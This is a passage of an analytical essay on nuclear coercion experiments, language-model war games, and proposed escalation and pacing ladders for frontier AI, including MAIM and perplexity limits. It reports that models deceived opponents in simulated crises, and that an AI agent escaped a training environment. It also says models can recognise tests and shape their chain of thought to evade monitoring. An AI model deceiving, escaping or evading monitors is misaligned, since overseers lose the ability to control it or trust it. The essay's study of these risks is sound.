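Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but no one can observe what would have happened without the April 2026 announcement. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single detail by giving similar people versions of a crisis that differ only in that detail and comparing their answers. Researchers have run far more of these experiments on nuclear threats than on displays of new weapons. The most relevant ones involve a threat to hand control of a nuclear launch to a computer.

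### Automating a nuclear threat

Schelling argued that giving up some control over a threat makes it stronger. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation strengthens threats in this way. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but had not said what he would do if it did.

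They then read a version in which Putin threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some copies the decision stayed with Putin, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of members of parliament (MPs). They measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join in crossing it anyway. The table compares the automated threat with the same threat under Putin's control.

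| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1%, against 38.5% (not significant) | Support about 9 points lower |

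The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The other two left it out, which made the automated and human-controlled threats more alike and any effect harder to detect.

Explicit threats were also more credible than vague ones. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought a Russian nuclear strike more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' average estimate of the likelihood of a strike rose less, from 34.3% to 38.5% when Putin kept control. A state that displays a weapon but only hints that it might use it is making the vaguer, weaker kind of threat.

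Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects of automation "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a general audience. Among 117 MPs, a change of 9 percentage points is about ten people.

The MPs thought Russia about equally likely to fire whether or not its threat was automated, yet more of them would give in to the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who cares only about the average outcome treats a firm estimate of 39% and a vague one the same way.

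### Why delegation makes restraint harder

Automation made obeying the threat seem riskier, as well as defying it. In the first survey, respondents put the risk that Russia would fire by mistake, even if NATO never crossed the line, more than 13 points higher when a computer was in charge. Automation raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by about the same amount.

A country's reason to comply with a threat is the difference between the risk of a strike if it defies the threat and the risk if it complies. Suppose that under human control people see a 50% chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line and a 20% chance if it does not, so that complying lowers the risk by 30 points. If automation adds 12 points to the first figure and 13 to the second, complying lowers the risk by only 29 points. Automation would then make the threat more frightening without giving NATO more reason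 to comply.

Respondents still became more reluctant to cross the line, so they may have been reacting to the overall danger. A government able to destroy the launch system might instead attack it before it misfired. MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, so assurance may weaken less among politicians.

Delegating a launch to a machine strongly signals willingness to launch because nobody has to bring themselves to give the order, but it also removes the person who could decide to wait. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system still left the launch decision to a person. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in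 a bunker.

A state that demonstrates a weapon but keeps it out of service can easily hold back from using it, and its rival may conclude that it always will.

The survey also did not test whether a rival would believe the claim, because Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents learned from a trusted source that the automated system existed and was switched on. A real government would be unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. It would also be tempted to bluff, since a false claim could bring the same advantage without the risk of an accident. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a rival that gives the claim a 50% chance of being true would raise its estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike by about 6 points instead of 12. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a moderate chance of automation might worry a government enough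 to consider backing down.

Members of the public who read an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, became more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Soviet officers reacted similarly to Assault Breaker, as did Chinese officers to AlphaGo. A threat that makes people more cautious during a crisis can also make their country a stronger opponent in the next one.

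### Players with a secret advantage

A threat has to be public to work, but some capabilities lose their value once the enemy learns of them. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied one such capability in a series of war games, simulated crises in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world made the decisions for each side. Some teams could exploit a flaw in the computers and communications that their opponent used to control its nuclear weapons.

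Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players with such an exploit used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had the exploit launched a nuclear attack. Determining whether the exploit caused those launches would require comparing these groups with groups that didn't have it.

The players' readiness to use the exploit fits Green and Long's account of clandestine capabilities, because a team that revealed the flaw as a warning might have nothing left to threaten with. In a short crisis, using the exploit immediately can look better than revealing it without using it.

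### Evidence from real crises

War-game players lose nothing if they misjudge a threat. Records of real crises don't have this weakness, but governments choose when to make threats, so researchers cannot assign them at random. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* uses new data on threats in real crises to examine why visible military moves help. Moving troops might tie a leader's hands by making it embarrassing to back down, or it might simply put the threatening side in a better position to fight.

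Post and Sechser found that mobilisations made compellent threats more effective, probably by changing the local balance of power. *Strength in Signals*, an earlier master's thesis by Post (2014), instead found that targets complied more often when a show of force made it harder for the threatener to back down, while spending more on the signal made no difference. The later study deserves more weight on this point because it set out to separate the two explanations. Even so, governments may mobilise mainly in crises they already expect to win.

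If the later study is right, it weakens the case for deterrence by demonstration alone. Unlike troops sent to a border, a prototype on a test range does not change who would win a battle at that border next week. The study concerns compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence, so a display might work somewhat better when the aim is only to discourage a new attack.

AI could affect whether threats are believed, because uncrewed weapons can reduce the sacrifice involved in using force. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that this makes American threats less convincing, since a state that hardly cares about a dispute can make them too. Chamberlain counted six successes in 11 American compellent threats during the Cold War and two in eight afterwards, when using force involved less sacrifice.

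Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the Cold War successes. He argues, for example, that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, rather than fear of the American navy, stopped Syria's tanks in 1970. Counting all three as failures lowers the Cold War success rate from 55% to 27%, almost the same as the 25% rate after the Cold War.

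Sechser thinks American signals are often too clear. When a government takes great care to protect its own soldiers, it shows that it is sensitive to casualties. President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011, so Muammar Gaddafi knew how far the United States would go. A display of uncrewed weapons could likewise persuade a rival that the owner will strike from a distance but will not risk much more than that.

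### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also replaced the human players with AI models, which can play many more games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, so Payne could measure how often the two matched.

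| Model | Share of opponents' ratings that called its resolve highly credible | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games in which a model played a copy of itself.)

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, which built trust that it then exploited. In the middle range, where nuclear weapons became involved, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

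GPT-5.2 had the best reputation for resolve but lost every game without a deadline against another model. Its opponents believed its stated intentions, which were usually to hold back. In these games it often had more nuclear weapons than its opponent, but the advantage did not help because nobody expected it to use them. Among these experiments, this is the closest case to a state with a known capability and a convincing record of restraint, and the opponents exploited that restraint.

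A deadline reversed the pattern. In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. Immediately afterward, on the last possible turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. A player's past restraint may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave once it faces certain defeat.

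Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included actual strikes as well as threats. The successes came from players who had already followed through on earlier threats. No model chose any of the eight options to make a concession or surrender.

The rules of the game probably explain part of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A player who gave way to a threat therefore lost territory automatically. According to one of Payne's appendices, a player also saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, after it had already acted. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which would have encouraged any model playing that leader to bluff.

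Accounts of the study disagree about how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne reports some tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. The lower figure may be an average across the models, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 86%, 79% and 64% of their own games, or 76% on average. The 95% figure includes every game in which either side used them.

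### Later tests, and newer models

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got much calmer results than Payne from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without any demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

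They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differed from Payne's. But their second version gives reason to doubt that the demonstrations kept the peace in the first.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. At least one side made nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games, but this difference may partly reflect the games' length, which averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would do so at least once in 74% of 16-turn games. With a 23% chance, the figure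 would be 98%.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can also change its answer. Touchent asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. When their side was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

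The most recent model in these tests is Claude Sonnet 5.5. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, the writer Fitoussi (2026) asked it whether to destroy an enemy missile battery at the cost of 1,000 civilian lives. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same bias.

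Jensen and colleagues, Touchent and Fitoussi all tested single decisions, so their results cannot show whether newer models keep their word more often than Payne's did. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use war games run with language models to inform policy until developers can make an auditable case that this is safe. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may also decide what happens after each move, so its errors become facts in the simulated world.

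### Being told and being shown

Neither survey respondents nor AI models face consequences for misjudging Putin. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, who suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. If so, they would be poor stand-ins for leaders whose own cities are at risk.

Ordinary citizens may be better stand-ins for elites than expected. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98% of the time. Nuclear questions are a partial exception, however. In Schwartz and Horowitz's own surveys, automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to MPs. Even MPs are imperfect stand-ins for a cabinet, which would have secret intelligence, military advice and time to argue.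 None of the surveys included the Chinese or Russian officials whom an American display would have to convince.

The experiments also don't test whether an observer believes that the capability is real, which a demonstration depends on. Schwartz and Horowitz told their respondents that the automated system was real, and Payne gave his models figures for both sides' arsenals. In the worked example at the start, this is like setting the challenger's belief in the capability close to 100%. The Homing Overlay Experiment showed that a real observer might be much less certain.

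A direct test would have to let players judge for themselves whether a weapon works. Some could read only an official claim, others could watch an edited video, and others could see the results of a trial that independent observers had inspected. Researchers could then measure how far each kind of evidence changed the players' estimate of the weapon, and whether it changed their decision about whether to attack.

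## Proposed escalation ladders for frontier AI

Payne's AI players chose their moves from a fixed list of increasingly severe actions. Governments that compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no agreed list of this kind, but two proposals would give them something similar. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, describes a ladder of responses that rivals would make to a state's bid for dominance through AI, starting with espionage and ending with physical attack. OpenAI's proposal, published in November 2026, describes a ladder of development, in which AI companies would stop at agreed levels of capability until they could show adequate safeguards.

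### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

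The ladder begins with espionage, through which a rival learns what the project is doing. The second step is covert sabotage, such as a cyberattack that degrades a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The third is open cyberattacks, and the last is physical strikes on data centres. This is mainly deterrence by denial, because the attacks would keep the project from achieving its goal.

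Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have two reasons to attack. A state that built superintelligence and controlled it could threaten every other state's survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. They consider loss of control highly likely if a state hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. To illustrate how fast such research could go, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that each do research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

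The scheme also assumes that AI projects are easy to find and damage. A US congressional commission has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily spot such a facility and that China would respond while it was being built. They believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, which only have to keep it stable. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and transparency about what happens inside them. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt.

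One precedent cited in support of MAIM is that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a state threatened under MAIM might hope for similar hesitation.

Under MAIM, an AI company or government that shows off an impressive model may convince its rivals that a bid for dominance is under way, and so invite the sabotage it wanted to avoid. A state that threatens to sabotage data centres with a cyberweapon risks losing the weapon by revealing it, because the target can repair the flaw once it learns of it. This makes the weapon a clandestine capability of the kind that Green and Long describe. Missile strikes, at the top of the ladder, need no demonstration, since everyone knows that a great power can hit a building. But the state's resolve is most doubtful there, because few people would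 readily believe that it would bomb another nuclear power's data centres.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A nuclear-armed state might not need to sabotage anyone's AI project if its own weapons already protected it, so MAIM is most persuasive if AI could take that protection away. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI-enabled weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn it. AI might undermine deterrence by making the ocean "transparent" and revealing submarines, by locating mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops the missiles that survive a first strike.

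Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued against this fear in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article. To avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, cut the enemy's leaders off from them, or intercept the missiles it launched. AI could help with each, but the attacker would still face physical limits and an enemy that adapts by moving, hiding and building decoys. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

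A disarming strike is hard to carry out, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% success rate would still face retaliation nearly two times out of three, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

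*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite side. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. A state with a lead in AI could then build the forces for a first strike so quickly that a state with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

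The table shows why cheap weapons could matter. If one missile has a 90% chance of destroying a launcher, two independent missiles have a 99% chance and three have 99.9%. But extra missiles help only if the attacker knows where the launcher is. The argument from cost is more convincing for missile silos, whose positions are known, than for submarines, which are hard to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case on submarines unless AI also transforms detection.

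MAIM could work even if the pessimists are wrong, because a government may sabotage a rival's project out of a mistaken fear for its nuclear deterrent.

### Objections to threatening sabotage

The most common objection is that red lines are hard to draw for AI. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Companies train new models all the time, and the same model may help design both medicines and weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND added in 2025 that the parallel with mutual assured destruction is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, which makes the state's resolve much easier to doubt.

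Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argues that deterrence can work without exact red lines and that states can clarify the lines through talks. *Superintelligence Strategy* already suggests one possible line, fully autonomous AI research. That line has a clear rationale, but companies are approaching it gradually. OpenAI's chief scientist says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models, so rivals could disagree for years about whether OpenAI had crossed the line.

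Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. A state could spread its computing over many sites, protect them underground, or keep copies of a finished model out of an attacker's reach. MAIM's defenders can answer that frontier AI still needs large data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide. But the size of a data centre may be a poor guide to what it produces. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A foreign intelligence service that watched only the largest sites could miss the project it was worried about.

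Dispersal makes another objection worse, which is that MAIM rewards striking early. Suppose a state sees a 40% chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance, which would cost the state 100 if it succeeded. Sabotage costs 20 in retaliation and lost trade. If the state strikes now, it has an 80% chance of stopping the project, so its expected loss is

20 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 28

Alternatively, it can wait until it knows what the project is for and strike only if the fear was justified. By then the rival has dispersed its computers, and sabotage has only a 30% chance of working. The expected loss from waiting is

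0.4 × (20 + 0.7 × 100) = 36

The state does better to strike immediately, even though the project is probably harmless. If sabotage would still work 60% of the time later, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 24, and the state would do better to wait and learn more. Striking and waiting have equal expected losses if later sabotage would work 50% of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation of transparency makes sense because a state that can see into its rival's data centres learns sooner whether it has anything to fear. The rival may refuse, though, because the same information would show an attacker where to strike. Siting data centres away from cities would reduce the number of people killed in an attack, but it might also make a government more willing to order one.

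### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

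Altman and Brockman proposed this for safety. They made no threat and no demand of a foreign government, and the limits would bind the companies that accepted them. They want common rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal still matters for deterrence, because rival governments would watch where the companies stopped and how fast they moved on.

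*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The post does not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company did not.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

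perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that always narrowed the choice to ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss. In this example, the loss is about 1.39.

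### What OpenAI's loss record shows

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's own record eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote it, and he also had the idea of basing common limits on perplexity and other measurements. The figures cover pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI tests each model on company code that it kept out of the training data.

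| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The first column of figures comes from OpenAI, and the others are calculated from it. Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. This is a problem for an escalation ladder, because observers who see perplexity fall can tell that new abilities may be coming but not which ones. When Iran enriched uranium from 20% to 60%, by contrast,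 its rivals knew what the step meant for a bomb.

The record also shows how fast OpenAI is progressing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

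Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. He thinks AI could bring many pretraining discoveries in quick succession as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

The steeper line rests on about nine months of data from one company's code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi, who wrote the post, doubts this. In the flat part of the curve, log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after pretraining.

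### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, based his 4 December reply on that gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company rewards a model for solving problems or writing working code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

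| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

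Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks they could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick.

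Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larger pretrained models also seem to behave better. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where a lower score is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan warns that these scores are hard to interpret because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

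Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, and had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Both companies therefore support limits in stages, and they disagree mainly about how to tell when a stage has been reached.

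### How controllable the two ladders are

The experience of nuclear programmes suggested four conditions for a ladder on which both sides can still stop. Neither proposal meets all of them.

| Condition | Sabotage under MAIM | Limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can see each rung | Only open attacks, since spying and covert sabotage depend on secrecy | Only if companies publish comparable figures or let inspectors in |
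| Nobody can easily skip a rung | A state could begin with missiles | Reinforcement learning can raise capability without crossing a limit on loss |
| There is time to respond | Possibly very little, since a cyberattack can take effect within hours | Months, at the pace of 2026 |
| The climbing side can step back down | It can stop spying, but cannot undo the destruction of a data centre | A company can withdraw a model, but keeps the methods |

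Covert sabotage is the weakest rung of MAIM because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or coding errors. A company whose run is sabotaged may never suspect it, and then its government would receive no warning and have no reason to stop. Or a company may blame a foreign power for an ordinary failure. In both cases, the two sides would disagree about which rung they were on.

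A limit on the ladder of development can itself make a later jump possible. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If companies may not train models below a certain loss but continue their research, they accumulate better methods without using them. Suppose that half of the recent decline in loss of 0.156 a year comes from such methods. A company that stopped at 0.76 for a year and then broke the agreement could fall to about 0.68 in a single training run, passing through the range where Pachocki expects unknown new abilities. A rival that stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still favour OpenAI's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could amend it later.

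The requirement to show that people can monitor a model may also become harder to meet with each rung. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as log-perplexity falls, and suggests that a first limit might stay in place until researchers develop a replacement for these methods. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the overhang would keep growing while companies waited.

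Even so, the ladder of development is the better candidate for control, because its worst failures come from poor measurement and secrecy, which companies and governments can address. A missile strike on a data centre, by contrast, would be hard to reverse even with better measurement.

### Verification

Outsiders would have to be able to check either ladder. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the history of nuclear test bans to examine how two rival states might do so. Daley begins with the talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

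Daley notes that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a hidden test, three random inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. Good intelligence would improve those odds, but neither number of inspections could come close to proof.

Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to warn each other before any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. This would be weaker than a limit on capability, because both sides could keep developing AI, but each would face less risk of a surprise. Daley thinks the agreement could appeal to both only if neither expects a short lead to become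 a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would lose too much by giving warning. The agreement would therefore be hardest to reach in the world that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but reveals more secrets. Restricting access protects secrets but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more from whatever they see.

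The amount of computation may also be a poor trigger. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the threshold would have to fall by almost 90% in two years to keep covering equally capable models. A lower threshold also covers many more harmless projects, which makes inspection more intrusive.

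Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could also check many of the measurements that Kaplan proposes, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI.

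METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, shows the limits of this approach. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers who trust METR can learn a good deal from this, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit whose report an American company can redact. Anthropic faced Daley's problem on the scale of a single company, because the most convincing evidence is also what a competitor would most like to see.

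Even a real pause is hard to prove without evaluators. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time to move engineers from capabilities to safety work and to train sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, so that their weights, the numbers that make up a model, are harder to steal. But smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay.

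Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus a costly signal and better evidence than the announcement. But the prospectus was still too vague for a rival to check which training run had moved, or by how much.

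### When it helps to know a rival's position

Daley's agreement assumes that both states would benefit from knowing more about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines when this is true. In their model, competitors trade safety for speed, and an accident harms all of them, whoever causes it. Races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

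Revealing the competitors' positions gives each side more reason to cut corners if they are close, but less if one is far ahead, because a little extra speed is then unlikely to change the result.

Some invented figures show how these effects balance. Suppose that the risk of a disaster is 10% if neither side knows where the other stands. If both know that the race is close, the risk is 20%, and if both know that one is far ahead, it is 2%. Let c be the chance that the race is in fact close. If the two sides reveal their positions, the average risk is

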